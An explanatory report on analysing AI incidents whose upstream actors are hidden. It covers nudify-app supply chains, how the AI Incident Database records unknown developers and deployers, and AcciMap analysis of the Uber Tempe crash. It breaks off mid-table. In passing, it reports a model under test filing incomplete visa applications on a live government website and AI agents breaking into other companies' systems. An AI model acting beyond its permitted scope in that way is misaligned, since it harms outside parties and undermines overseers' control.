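# Systemic accident analysis of AI incidents when upstream actors are unidentified

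## AI incidents, the actors behind them, and what it means for one to be hidden

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system allegedly caused or nearly caused harm. The AI Incident Database (AIID), a public collection compiled by its editors mainly from news reports, uses roughly this definition. Legal definitions tend to be narrower. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) notes that the EU AI Act's definition of "serious incidents" excludes near misses.

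Systemic accident analysis is a family of methods that explain a harm by how people, organisations and technology interacted across a whole system, rather than by one root cause. The methods come from safety science, the study of accidents in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and medicine. Investigators in those fields usually know from the start who built the machine and who was running it. Investigators of AI incidents often know neither, especially when the incident involves deepfakes (realistic images, video or audio faked with AI).

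### One picture and the chain behind it

Suppose a picture that appears to show a colleague naked turns up in a large office's group chat. Someone took her portrait from the staff page and used an AI tool to fabricate the rest. Nobody recognises the account that posted it, and the account disappears within hours. Nobody in the office knows who made the picture, which app produced it, or which model (the trained program that generates the image) the app relies on.

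The person who made the fake picture could have left her portrait alone, and the colleagues who forwarded the fake could have reported it instead. There are also many upstream actors, meaning anyone whose contribution came before the final harmful act. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) draws on more than a hundred sources to sort the technologies behind faked intimate images into eleven categories. These categories give a fair idea of who might have contributed to this one.

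The app's operator is the actor closest to the user. Some apps, usually called nudify apps, exist only to "undress" photographs, and their operators' surest precaution would have been not to run the business. The operator of a general image app could have blocked requests to undress people. Further upstream, the model maker could have kept nude images out of the training data, but Ding and colleagues note that models have produced child abuse imagery even after their makers filtered the data. And once a company releases a model for anyone to download, others can retrain it to produce nude images. Still, the choice of training data matters. DeepNude, an undressing app from 2019, could not produce images of men because its maker had trained it only on images of women.

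Other firms never touch the image but provide services the app uses. A host keeps the app's website online and could drop it as a customer. The publication Indicator audited 85 nudify sites and found that Amazon and Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of them, and that 53 used Google's sign-in. An app store could reject the app. In 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, counted 55 such apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's, with more than 705 million downloads in all. Both companies removed dozens of them after press coverage, so they were evidently able to act. Payment processors could refuse to handle the money, as 47 state attorneys general asked Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and others to do in 2025.

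Lawmakers and regulators, at the top, could have put duties on any of these firms, but in the United States they mostly have not. Ding and colleagues read 63 state laws on the subject and found five that explicitly target technology companies; most of the others target the individual who made, solicited or shared the image. The only technology firms the federal Take It Down Act covers are platforms, which must remove a reported image within 48 hours. People at the office have already seen the image by then.

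Saying that an actor "could have prevented" an incident is a weaker claim than it sounds, because people find ways around restrictions. Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models of real people in April 2025, and users promptly re-uploaded more than 5,000 of them to a rival site, Hugging Face. Yet a month later MrDeepFakes, a site for faked sexual images with over 650,000 users, shut down permanently after a supplier withdrew its service. The site also reported losing data, so the supplier's withdrawal may not have been the only cause. How much any one actor could have changed depends on how easily another could replace it, which a list of actors does not show.

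### Three questions that sound like one

A chain like this raises three questions: what contributed to the harm, who did it, and who should answer for it. Most people combine them by asking whose fault the picture is. Each question needs different evidence, and an investigator can settle one while knowing almost nothing about the others.

A contributing factor is a condition, decision or missing safeguard that helped cause the harm, whether or not anyone is to blame for it. Investigators can sometimes find one without knowing who was behind it. If the office's IT staff identify the app that made the picture, they can upload photographs of themselves and see whether it asks for proof of consent. If it does not, they have found a missing safeguard, even if they do not know who owns the app.

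Identifying who did it may explain very little. If the police traced the picture to a man in accounts, nobody would yet know how he found the app, how he paid for it, or why it was still online.

Who should answer for the harm depends on law and people's moral views as well as on the facts. Ding and colleagues compare two state laws that illustrate this. In Arkansas, the attorney general may sue the developer of an image generator that someone used to make a deepfake if the developer had no reasonable safeguards. Texas made it an offence to create such an image but exempted developers of publicly accessible AI software. The same missing safeguard can therefore contribute equally to a deepfake in either state, but the developer faces that kind of suit only in Arkansas.

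In *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) similarly distinguish the actors who are factually responsible for part of a system from those the law holds to account. They argue that under European data protection law, a small company that rents an AI service will probably count as the party in charge, even though the provider largely decides how the service behaves.

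Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) examined 962 AIID incidents in *From Incidents to Insights* and found no link between having an identifiable responsible party and better accountability. Many incidents in which a large technology company had both built and run the system drew little or no formal response. Incidents with no known developer or deployer (in AIID's terms, whoever produced the system and whoever was responsible for it in use) made up 29% of those with a tagged response, about three times their share of the database. Those responses came from victims, parents and legislators, since there was no known company to respond. Only 48 incidents had a tagged response, and AIID draws almost entirely on English-language media, so this pattern comes from a small and skewed sample.

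### Three degrees of hiddenness

"Unknown actor" can also mean several things. An *unnamed* actor is one whose role the analyst knows but whose identity the analyst does not. The person who posted the office picture is unnamed, and so is whoever made the model behind it. There must have been a model, but Ding and colleagues observe that nudify sites do not specify which one they use. The supplier that brought down MrDeepFakes, perhaps the actor with the largest effect in that story, is also unnamed. The site's closing notice called it only a "critical service provider".

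An *opaque* actor is one that the analyst knows exists, and can often name, but whose actions are unknown. For example, the attorneys general complained that sellers of deepfake tools display payment companies' logos on their pages. From a logo, the analyst can infer which company probably handles the payments, but not whether anyone there ever checked the seller or ignored a complaint about it.

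The third degree is the *unsuspected* actor, whom the analyst does not know exists. For example, a company that builds on a language model can add a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's own words. Several companies in a row may each add one. *Position is Power* (2025) describes how each organisation sees only its own addition, while deployers and users are often unaware that others have added anything. An analyst investigating a chatbot's harmful answer could examine the user, the app and the model, and never think to look for a fourth party whose system prompt made the difference.

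How hidden an actor is depends on who is looking. The nudify site's web host may have the operator's billing address on file, while the operator is unnamed to the victim. An actor can also move from one degree of hiddenness to another. When the police name the man in accounts, he stops being unnamed, but if he refuses to talk, he becomes opaque.

Unnamed actors are the only hidden actors that are at all easy to count. Neither the developer nor the deployer was known in 9.4% of the incidents that Richards and colleagues examined (about 90 cases), and 80% of those cases involved deepfakes. In one, a caller used a synthetic copy of a son's voice to swindle two people in Canada. Nobody can produce the equivalent figure for unsuspected actors, because an actor can't be counted until someone suspects it was involved.

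### Why firms in the chain cannot see each other

Cobbe and colleagues give reasons to doubt that anyone in the chain knows all of it, so an analyst may not be able to reconstruct it just by getting people to talk. Companies now build software from services that other companies run, with data passing between them. For example, one firm's system detects a face in a video, a second firm's service identifies the person, and a third firm's raises an alert. These firms depend on each other, but they may not have agreed to work together or even know of one another. A firm generally knows its direct suppliers and customers, and perhaps the next step beyond them. Cobbe and colleagues call the limit of this knowledge the accountability horizon. The chain can also change from one use to the next, because the data's route may depend on what each service finds in it, so the full chain may only become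 apparent after the outcome.

Commercial secrecy is only part of the explanation. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) lists three reasons why a firm that uses an AI system may not know of risks its suppliers built in. The suppliers may be withholding what they know. They may not realise that they created a risk. Or the risk may come from the way several suppliers' technologies interact, and appear only when the system goes into use. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) compares such a chain of suppliers to a blended soup. Risks from these interactions are especially difficult to investigate, because interviews can't reveal what nobody knew.

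Outside researchers have tried to map the AI supply chain from public documents. For *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) ran automated searches on 36 large model providers, collected over 13,000 documents, and had a language model extract every relationship they described. The resulting map covers about 9,700 organisations, more than half of which appear in fewer than three entries. It is densest around the big providers, omits private deals, and excludes individual people by design. A nudify app that one person runs on a downloaded model is therefore among the cases it is least likely to cover.

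Model makers can see even less of how their models are used when people download them. Cobbe and colleagues had mainly rented services in mind, where the provider at least has an account to bill. Someone who copies a model onto their own computer doesn't necessarily need an account, so the model maker may not know even who its direct users are.

### From root causes to systems

Safety science had its own reasons for looking past the nearest actor. The classic case is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986. At the televised hearings, the physicist Richard Feynman demonstrated that the rubber of an O-ring seal failed in the cold. A root-cause analysis could stop there and recommend a better seal. But Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, stress that some people at NASA and its contractors already knew of the danger. The harder question is why the organisation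 flew anyway. The sociologist Diane Vaughan traced this to a "normalization of deviance", in which social, economic and political conditions inside the programme obscured one safety concern after another, and a better seal would not have changed those conditions.

Sometimes no single failed part explains an accident. *An evaluation of the formalised AcciMap approach for accident analysis in healthcare* (Igene, Johnson and Long, 2021) uses the case of a 67-year-old woman who went into an American hospital for a scan of the blood vessels in her brain and underwent an invasive heart procedure meant for someone else. A nurse telephoned for the intended patient but got this woman instead. The same nurse later noticed that the woman's chart showed no consent, although the day's schedule listed it as given. A doctor was surprised at how little the chart contained, then explained the procedure to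 the woman, who signed the consent form. The hospital's review found several distinct errors, none of which could have caused the mix-up alone.

Igene and colleagues argue that root-cause techniques handle such cases badly because they follow a line of cause and effect and concentrate on errors made near the patient. The alternative they describe goes back to the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, who in 1997 described a hazardous activity as a stack of levels: government, regulators, company, management, staff and the work itself. Decisions pass down the stack, information about how things are going passes back up, and safety depends on every level.

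An accident can happen even when every component works as intended, a point Kroll and colleagues take from the engineer Nancy Leveson. In the case of the office picture, the app did what its operator built it to do, the payment cleared, and the website stayed up. Kroll and colleagues also advise analysts to presume that the people running a system were trying in good faith to avoid failure. That assumption does not hold in the office case, because the man who used the app and its operator both wanted the result that everyone else calls the failure.

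The investigation does not carry over either. In May 2016 a Tesla driving on its Autopilot feature hit a truck in Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) compares two accounts of the crash. Tesla said that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the white trailer against a bright sky, and emphasised the driver's duty to stay engaged. Unlike Tesla, the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, treated the car's design as a contributing factor. It found that the design had allowed the driver to disengage for long periods, and that the system could not have identified the crossing truck.

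AI incidents are rarely investigated this way. The AI Incident Database (AIID) was inspired by aviation's accident databases, but Richards and colleagues note that it has no investigators and depends on media reports. They cite one study that identified 24 sources of risk from published accounts of a single fatal crash involving an Uber self-driving car, and add that this was possible because regulators had investigated the crash. Most incidents in the database have no regulator's report.

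Governments are starting to respond, mainly with the largest developers in mind. *'Urgency Is Real'* (Common Dreams, September 2026) reported that experts were calling for a federal agency to investigate AI incidents. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief (GovAI, September 2026), found that recent cases of AI agents breaking into other companies' systems had led to limited, voluntary investigations at best, and that EU rules do not require an independent investigation. *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that a US review board for cyber and AI incidents was still only proposed in a bill in mid-November.

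The reporting channels now being built also assume that a developer knows something went wrong. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how an Anthropic model under test filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live government website, and how Anthropic itself reported this to the government. It could report the incident because it was running the test. Nobody is in that position with the picture in the office chat. The app's operator has good reason to keep quiet, and the model maker, the host and the payment processor have probably never heard of the picture.

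## What incident databases and reporting forms record about actors

When no company comes forward and no regulator investigates, the public usually learns about a faked picture from a news story, if at all. An editor at the AI Incident Database (AIID) may then turn the story into a record using an attribution schema, a fixed set of fields for who built the AI system, who used it and who was harmed. What researchers can later learn about unidentified actors depends a good deal on what editors enter when they don't know the answer.

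### The four fields of an AIID record

Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, set out the current rules. An editor files the source, writes a neutral account of the event (usually about 500 characters) and fills in four fields:

- The *alleged developer* built, trained or supplied the AI technology, or materially produced it in some other way.
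- The *alleged deployer* selected, operated, implemented or authorised the system in the real world, or intentionally used it.
- The *alleged harmed or nearly harmed parties* can be people, groups, institutions or property interests, or something as abstract as "epistemic integrity", roughly people's ability to find out what is true.
- The *implicated systems* are the products, models, platforms or workflows that played a part.

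The deployer field is broad. Richards and colleagues used an older definition, based on responsibility for the system in use; the new one explicitly includes users and attackers. In the office case, the man who faked the picture and the company that runs the app would both be deployers. If the company also built the app, it would be a developer too, like the model maker. These three had very different chances to prevent the picture, but the record has only two roles for them.

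Atherton and McGregor give editors one causal test for deciding whether an event gets a record. An event doesn't belong in the database if the particular harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. The test concerns the AI system as a whole, and none of the four fields records how one actor's conduct made another's possible. The site lists "related entities" on each actor's page, but this mostly means only that two names appear in the same incident. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers not to infer ownership, partnership or control from it.

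A hidden tool can also keep an incident out of the database. Editors may open a record without knowing the exact model, but they need a source that establishes that some AI capability was involved, and Atherton and McGregor caution that a detection tool's verdict alone may not be enough. The woman in the office knows that the picture is fake, but she may not know whether someone made it with an AI app or by hand in photo-editing software. Even if a newspaper covered the story, the database's editors would have little evidence that AI was involved unless somebody found the app or the man confessed. The database therefore probably misses many of the incidents whose actors are best hidden.

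### Incident 610: Almendralejo

In September 2023, more than twenty girls in Almendralejo, a town in south-western Spain, reported fake nude pictures of themselves that someone had made by running ordinary photographs through an undressing app. Editors of the AI Incident Database recorded the case as *Incident 610*, using 11 news reports. They list the developers as "Deepfake technology developers" and "Image generation technology developers", and the deployer as "Unnamed perpetrators in Almendralejo". They list the harmed parties as "Unnamed victims in Almendralejo" and epistemic integrity, and the implicated systems as "Image generation technology" and "Deepfake technology".

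An older version of the record, preserved on the AI Incident Database's *Unnamed victims in Almendralejo* page, listed the developer as "unknown". By 2026, editors had replaced this with "Unknown deepfake technology developers" and "Unknown image generator developers", as the database's *Unknown image generator technology* page shows. They later dropped the word "Unknown". None of these versions of the developer field named the app's maker.

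The last change follows from the new rules. Atherton and McGregor want to remove generic "Unknown" tags because they convey no useful role and distort the database's totals. They want editors who lack a name to enter a role that the evidence supports, such as "scammers" or "chatbot developers". This makes searching easier, and a researcher interested in the makers of deepfake tools will now find Incident 610. But the new label looks more like an identification than the old one did, even though it records only that somebody must have built whatever made the pictures.

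The word "unnamed" in the deployer field is misleading for a different reason: the entry would look the same if the police had never found a suspect. Editorji's *Spain*, a news item relaying the BBC's reporting, says that police had identified 11 local boys, who reportedly shared the pictures on WhatsApp and Telegram. All the suspects were between 12 and 14. The Spanish data protection agency later fined those responsible, according to OECD's *Spain Fines Minors for AI-Generated Sexual Images of Adolescents* (2025). So the authorities know who the perpetrators are, and the database has good reason not to print children's names.

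The AI Incident Database's *Unknown* page lists an unknown party as both developer and deployer in a 2014 incident in which a computer program allegedly dismissed an employee and locked them out of the building. The employee presumably knew who their employer was, so "unknown" here must mean that the database didn't have the name.

Editors thus have a reasonable way to record an unnamed actor, but not an opaque one, because they can enter the company's name but have no field for what it did, neglected or knew. They have nothing to enter for an unsuspected actor. Atherton and McGregor sensibly tell editors to name no specific entity when even the role is uncertain. But a gap in an old record can also mean that nobody looked, because editors who correct the record for another reason don't have to research its implicated systems.

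Atherton and McGregor also forbid editors to guess the developer from the visual style of an image or from which tools are popular. This rule is reasonable, since a wrong guess would accuse a real company. Editors can explain the uncertainty in an optional free-text note, and the guide supplies a template stating that the specific model or developer "has not been publicly identified". However, nobody can sort or count incidents by this note.

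When the tool is unknown, the database also can't show whether the same supplier is involved in repeated incidents, which is the sort of pattern a safety database ought to reveal. The database groups repeated failures as "variants" of one incident only if the same AI system was involved and the causes and harms were similar. If the system is unknown in either case, Atherton and McGregor advise a looser link. Editors have linked Almendralejo only as a "similar" incident to one at a school in Illinois, where deepfake nudes targeted 22 students. The same app may have produced both sets of pictures, but readers can't tell from the link.

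### Platforms, hosts and payment firms

Platforms have no field of their own. WhatsApp and Telegram are missing from the entries for Incident 610. In other records, editors have listed Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok as implicated systems, and the AI Incident Database's *Unknown image generator developers* page lists Snapchat the same way in a case from a Louisiana school. This agrees with the current rule, under which a platform that merely carried the material is a system, and is a deployer only if the company itself operated or materially implemented the AI. Entries do not always match the rule. The AI Incident Database's *Deepfake technology developers* page lists TikTok as the deployer in an incident about a fake video of Senator Elizabeth Warren, but as an implicated system in two deepfake scams.

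Listing Instagram in the field for implicated systems treats it as a channel through which harm passed, but it also belongs to a company whose staff decide what to remove and how quickly. In 2025, an account under the name Jessica Foster, an invented pro-Trump soldier with apparently AI-generated photographs, attracted a large following and steered people towards paid adult content. The record lists Instagram as an implicated system, and its written description adds that Meta later removed the profile. There is no field for how many complaints Meta had received by then or whether anyone there had looked at the account earlier.

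Meta's removal of the account counts as an incident response under Atherton and McGregor's definition, which covers any concrete action someone takes because of an incident. The database can therefore record a platform's response to a harm, but it has no place to record the platform's contribution to that harm.

Accountability researchers often discuss the problem of "many hands", in which so many people contribute to an outcome that nobody seems responsible for it. Richards and colleagues add that some contributors can hide others, which they think is another reason platforms matter. A platform that lets people post deepfakes under a pseudonym, without declaring where the deepfakes came from, conceals the developer, the deployer and the human perpetrator. Richards and colleagues found that public debate about deepfakes largely missed this. If they are right, platforms are one reason the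 other fields so often lack a name.

Web hosts, app stores and payment processors are even less likely to be recorded. Atherton and McGregor allow "other relevant infrastructure" under implicated systems, so an editor could list a payment network there, but the rules don't require this. News stories about an incident at a school or an office also seldom identify who processed the app's subscriptions.

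### What other taxonomies record

The AIID also hosts several taxonomies from other groups for the same incidents. Sidhu and colleagues explain that this is deliberate, on the view that reasonable people may classify an incident differently. They also note that nobody has applied any of them to the whole database.

Two taxonomies come from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. The older one covers about 100 incidents, according to the *CSETv0* page of the AI Incident Database (AIID), and separates roles better than the AIID's own fields do. Annotators name the system's developer and up to three parties who had operational control over the system, or control over those who did. Another field lists every named entity with a significant relationship to the event, so it could include a platform or payment company, but it doesn't record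 each entity's role. For the end user, annotators record only whether the system was meant for experts or for the general public.

The CSETv0 field for causes, "Causative factors within AI system", is much narrower. Annotators choose among three types of failure. In a *specification* failure, the system did not do what its designer or operator really intended. In a *robustness* failure, a change in the surroundings or the input made it unsafe. In an *assurance* failure, nobody could adequately monitor or control it. A nudify app that undresses a photograph on request has done what its operator intended, with the kind of input the operator expected, and none of the three types fits it well. The taxonomy dates from a time when the incidents were of a different kind. Annotators judged 72 of them to be accidents and only 4 to be deliberate or expected, with the rest unclear.

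CSET's *Adding structure to AI Harm* introduces its later framework, which focuses on harm and separates harm that happened from harm that might yet happen. CSET advises users to adapt the framework to the limits of their data. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* reports that CSET has used it to classify more than 200 AIID incidents. CSETv1, the version for the AIID, has unusually careful rules for missing identities. Annotators decide whether the harmed party is "potentially identifiable". Under the AI Incident Database's definition, they should answer yes if the identifying information exists and someone could in principle discover it, even if they don't have it themselves.

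CSET applies that question only to the people harmed, but it would be useful for perpetrators and toolmakers too. For the boys in Almendralejo, the answer would have been yes from the start, since the pictures had moved between classmates' phones. It might be no for someone who ran a downloaded model on their own computer and posted the result through an anonymous account. An investigator with limited time would want to know which sort of unknown they were facing.

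The causal taxonomy from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of AI risks, does not include names. It covers what kind of entity was the main cause, whether the outcome was intended, and whether it occurred before or after deployment. The AIID's entry for Almendralejo reads "Human", "Intentional" and "Post-deployment". All three labels could be assigned on the day the story broke, without anyone knowing which human was responsible. A language model assigns the labels in a pipeline run by a company called Arcola AI. The MIT AI Risk Repository reports that about half of all incidents were labelled intentional and only 2% pre-deployment.

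The drawback of this simplicity is that each incident gets only one main cause, at one stage. The boys' decision to use the app is recorded as the cause instead of the operator's decision to offer it. The timing label is also easy to misread. It refers to the stage at which the risk appears, so the 2% does not mean that decisions before deployment seldom contribute. A model maker who leaves nude images in the training data makes such a decision months or years before anyone creates a fake nude of a classmate, but the incident is still labelled "post-deployment".

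In the Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy (GMF), as Sidhu and colleagues describe it, annotators record what the system was for, what technology it used and what technical fault led to the misbehaviour. They mark each label as "known" or "potential". For the Almendralejo app, an annotator could enter image generation as known and a particular type of neural network as potential. The AIID's actor fields instead describe every developer and deployer as "alleged", whether the evidence is a court's finding or speculation in one newspaper. Using the same two levels for actors would let an editor record a probable supplier without asserting it, although the worry about accusing the wrong company would remain.

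| Schema | What annotators record about actors | What they do when the actor is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| AIID core fields | Developer, deployer and harmed party; platforms usually go under systems | Enter a role such as "scammers", or no specific entity if the role is uncertain |
| CSETv0 | Developer, up to three parties in control, other named entities | Can mark intent and technical cause as unclear; no separate mark for a missing actor's role |
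| CSETv1 | Whether a specific harmed party is potentially identifiable | Answer yes if someone could in principle find out; harmed parties only |
| MIT causal taxonomy | The kind of entity that was the main cause, with intent and timing | Classify as usual, since no name is necessary |
| GMF | Nothing; it covers goals, methods and technical failures | Can mark a technical label as "potential" |

### Reporting forms

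The databases rely on press reports, while official reporting forms usually depend on someone inside the company. Sidhu and colleagues find that regulations and standards typically make the organisations that develop, provide or deploy an AI system responsible for monitoring it. California's SB 53, for example, requires the developer of a frontier model (one of the most capable models) to report critical safety incidents to the state.

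A company investigating an incident can use evidence that journalists do not have. Sidhu and colleagues mention logs of what users and AI agents did, changes to the system after release, documented safeguards, and the routes by which staff approve decisions or escalate problems. An analyst would look in these records for contributing factors inside an organisation. Sidhu and colleagues also summarise a proposal by Dixon and Frase (2025) before offering their own template. Under that proposal, reports would cover the type of incident, the harm and its severity, technical data, the people and organisations affected, and the surrounding context. A host or payment firm would presumably have to be recorded under "context".

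The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has a common reporting framework that it hopes will become a global benchmark. The framework defines an incident broadly enough for a systemic account, including harm to which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems leads "directly or indirectly". This could cover harm that stems from a model maker's early choices.

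Somebody still has to fill in the form, and in a case like the office picture, nobody upstream is likely to do it. Even companies that watch their systems closely miss many problems. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. They add that some harms, especially diffuse ones, are discovered only if the people affected complain. A victim's complaint can describe the picture and the account that posted it, but not the safeguards that somebody at the app company decided against.

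### How many incidents have an unknown actor

Richards and colleagues made the most thorough count, using a copy of the AIID downloaded on 10 March 2025, when it held 962 incidents and 4,743 news reports. In almost 45% of incidents, one organisation was both developer and deployer. In roughly 27%, the developer and deployer were both known but different. Only one of the two was known in about 19%, and neither was known in 9.4%.

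The actors involved vary with who is harmed. Large technology companies were the developer or deployer in 35% of all incidents, and in 68% of those where one organisation filled both roles. Richards and colleagues compiled the list of 16 such companies themselves, with the help of Google searches. Where one of these companies had both built and run the system, users were among those harmed in 76% of cases, including 41 Tesla crashes. The developer was harder to identify when the victim had not chosen to use the AI but encountered it while doing something else, such as applying for a job. In these incidents, the developer could not be identified in 32% of cases and was a third party in another 25%.

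In the incidents where neither actor was known, people had shared most of the deepfakes anonymously on social media. Richards and colleagues also count 44 attempted or successful scams in this group. In one, scammers posing as Brad Pitt used faked selfies over 18 months to persuade a French interior decorator to divorce her husband and send them $850,000.

In these figures, an actor is "unknown" if the database doesn't identify it, even if someone else has. Richards and colleagues used the developer and deployer fields, after some cleaning so that labels such as "unknown-hacker" counted as unknown. They give Almendralejo as a typical case in which neither party is known, although the police had identified 11 boys a year and a half before the download. Some of the other 90 or so incidents may be similar. The 9.4% therefore probably overestimates the share of incidents whose perpetrators nobody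 has found. It underestimates how often the toolmaker is hidden, because it leaves out every incident with a known user and an unknown developer.

The findings on official responses need more care. By March 2025, AIID editors had tagged 163 reports across 48 incidents as official responses from developers or deployers. One incident had 28 of these reports, and 25 incidents had one each. Neither the developer nor the deployer was known in 29% of the 48 incidents, and a single organisation held both roles in 33%. This means that, across the whole database, roughly 15% of incidents with neither actor known had a tagged response, compared with under 4% of incidents where one organisation had both developed and deployed the system.

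Hiding from view did not make companies more likely to respond. Richards and colleagues found that 97% of the tagged "responses" did not meet the database's own definition. These included reactions from victims and legislators, and remarks that companies had made to journalists, often to blame someone else. Only five of the 163 were official responses that a company had volunteered. The paper once gives the total as 64, but 163 is the figure consistent with the 97%. The 15% is therefore better read as a measure of public alarm about deepfakes than of accountability.

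The five official responses gave the public almost no account of the contributing factors, even though every actor was identified. They include Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day of its launch, and a report on a security robot that ran into a 16-month-old boy in a shopping centre. The companies promised to learn and improve, but Richards and colleagues found nothing in the responses about what the companies had learned or would do differently.

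Richards and colleagues acknowledge that the sample has limits beyond its reliance on English-language media. Journalists prefer incidents that are surprising or controversial, and few of the incidents they cover reach the AIID. A handful of people, most of them current or former editors, have submitted hundreds of reports each. One told Richards and colleagues that they stopped looking for articles on an incident when new ones added nothing interesting, or when they ran out of time. The number of reports on an incident therefore does not reliably show how much attention it received.

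MIT Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, an undated page that also uses AIID data, puts the share of incidents with unknown developers at "almost a half". In Richards and colleagues' data, that share was at most 28.5%, because both actors were known in the other 71.5% of incidents. Deepfakes may have become a larger part of the database between the two counts, or the tracker may classify labels such as "scammers" differently. The page gives no criteria for counting a developer as unknown, so it is unclear which explanation is right.

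Repeating either count has since become harder. Under the old labels, a researcher could at least search for the word "unknown", but the results were unreliable. One incident, about faked images of the Indian actor Shilpa Shetty, had four entries for unknown deployers: "Unknown malicious actors", "Unknown scammers", "Unknown scammers impersonating Shilpa Shetty" and "Unknown content creators". Nobody knew whether these were four groups or one person. Another incident had a deployer listed as "UNKNOWN Files", which seems to be the name of an account.

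Now that editors are replacing these labels, the same search will miss many of the incidents it used to find. The title of the AI Incident Database's *Deepfake creators* page no longer contains the word "unknown", though its web address still does. A researcher would have to decide whether each label stands for a missing name. Atherton and McGregor warn that merging and renaming entries can change the totals even if no new incident has occurred, and recommend that anyone who publishes a count give the date of their copy of the database.

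The database has also grown quickly and unevenly. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 incidents that editors added between May and July 2026. Scams and impersonation account for 27 of them and sexual images for 12. Judging by the titles, about 15 concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton explains that reports of faked election videos there had prompted a closer look at the local press and then a search of older coverage. The search was worthwhile because many of the Kosovo incidents had received little or no attention abroad, but it doesn't show whether Kosovo has more deepfakes than its neighbours. A jump in incidents with unknown actors could likewise result from an editor spending a few weeks reading about anonymous scams.

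## Mapping factors and functions: AcciMap and FRAM

An AcciMap is a diagram of how one actor's decision made another's possible, which no field in an incident database shows. Jens Rasmussen, who described hazardous work as a stack of levels, demonstrated the method on a tanker crash that spilled oil into a reservoir. Analysts have since used it to study contaminated drinking water, train derailments and a mistaken police shooting. The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) has no levels, and an analyst can use it without entering any actors. Each method lets an analyst describe a different part of an incident without knowing who was behind it.

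### How an analyst builds an AcciMap

An AcciMap usually has six levels, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

| Level | Example of a factor | Evidence an analyst usually needs |
|---|---|---|
| Government policy and budgeting | A state allows road tests without a special permit | Laws, budgets, records of political decisions |
| Regulators and associations | No technical standard covers test vehicles | Standards, permits, enforcement records |
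| Company management and local government | A company has no safety plan | Internal policies, audits, interviews with managers |
| Technical and operational management | Engineers switch off a safety feature | Design documents, shift rosters, training and defect records |
| Physical processes and actor activities | A driver looks at a phone | Logs, video, interviews with those involved and their colleagues |
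| Equipment and surroundings | A road sign is small and unlit | Inspection of the scene and the equipment |

The upper levels of an AcciMap are much harder to fill than the lower ones. *RAC Foundation RCIP Feasibility Study* (Barrow, 2019) matched the data fields in a research database on fatal road crashes in England, which relies on police files, to the AcciMap levels they could inform. About 74% of the matches were on the two lowest levels and about 1% on central government. Police files are good evidence of what happened on the road, but analysts need other sources to learn why the road or the car was like that.

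Stanton (2022), in *Road Collision Investigation Project*, describes the procedure that investigators in a British trial applied to 37 collisions. HPOG's *The AcciMap approach*, a guide from an oil and gas industry group, adds rules for wording and checking. Together they give five steps:

1. *List the actors.* The analyst goes through the levels and writes down every person, organisation or object that could have played a part. The result is called an ActorMap.
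2. *Collect the factors.* For each actor, the analyst looks for actions, decisions and omissions that led towards the harm. The wording should make clear what could have been different, so "inadequate training" is acceptable and "training" is not.
3. *Place the factors on levels.* A pilot's mistake goes near the bottom and the airline's training policy goes higher up.
4. *Draw the causal links.* An arrow from A to B means that B would probably not have happened without A, and that no other factor needs to go between them.
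5. *Derive recommendations.* The analyst writes at least one for each factor that somebody could change, control or compensate for, and identifies the party responsible for carrying it out.

HPOG's own instructions leave out the ActorMap. The analyst starts with the immediate events at the bottom and works upwards, asking how each one came about. This can help when actors are hidden, because the analyst may find that somebody must have made a particular decision without yet knowing who. An analyst who starts with a list of actors will mostly search among those they have already thought of.

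### The Uber collision in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car run by Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's own driving system. One operator sat at the wheel to take over if the system failed, and records indicate that the operator's phone was streaming a television show.

*Models and Methods for Collision Analysis* (Stanton, 2019), published a year later, includes an ActorMap and an AcciMap of the collision. It adds two levels above government, for national and international bodies. The ActorMap runs from standards organisations at the top, through the authorities in California and Arizona, Uber and Volvo, to the driver, the pedestrian, her bicycle and the road signs.

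The upper half of the AcciMap shows why the car was in Arizona. California's regulators had revoked the registrations of Uber's cars in a dispute over test permits, and Arizona's governor encouraged the company to test there instead. Stanton placed two of Uber's testing decisions lower down. Uber's engineers had disabled Volvo's emergency braking because false alarms would make the ride jerky, and its operators worked eight-hour shifts alone. The bottom of the map contains the phone, the late swerve, and a paved strip in the middle of the road that looked like a pedestrian crossing.

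Stanton then made recommendations for each level. For example, governments should require permits for road tests, companies should put two drivers in each car and leave its safety systems on, and drivers should put their phones in the glovebox.

He had only a short preliminary report from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) and press coverage. The NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), came eight months after his analysis. Macrae (2022) used it in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, where he re-analysed the crash from 48 documents: 18 from the NTSB investigation, 7 from Uber and 23 from the press. Macrae sorted his findings into categories of risk and did not draw an AcciMap, but most of them would fit an obvious level of one. Because he cites his sources for each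 finding, readers can see where the upper-level factors came from.

| Upper-level factor | Sources Macrae cites |
|---|---|
| Uber had no safety management system or overall safety plan | NTSB only |
| Uber had no routine check that operators were watching the road | NTSB only |
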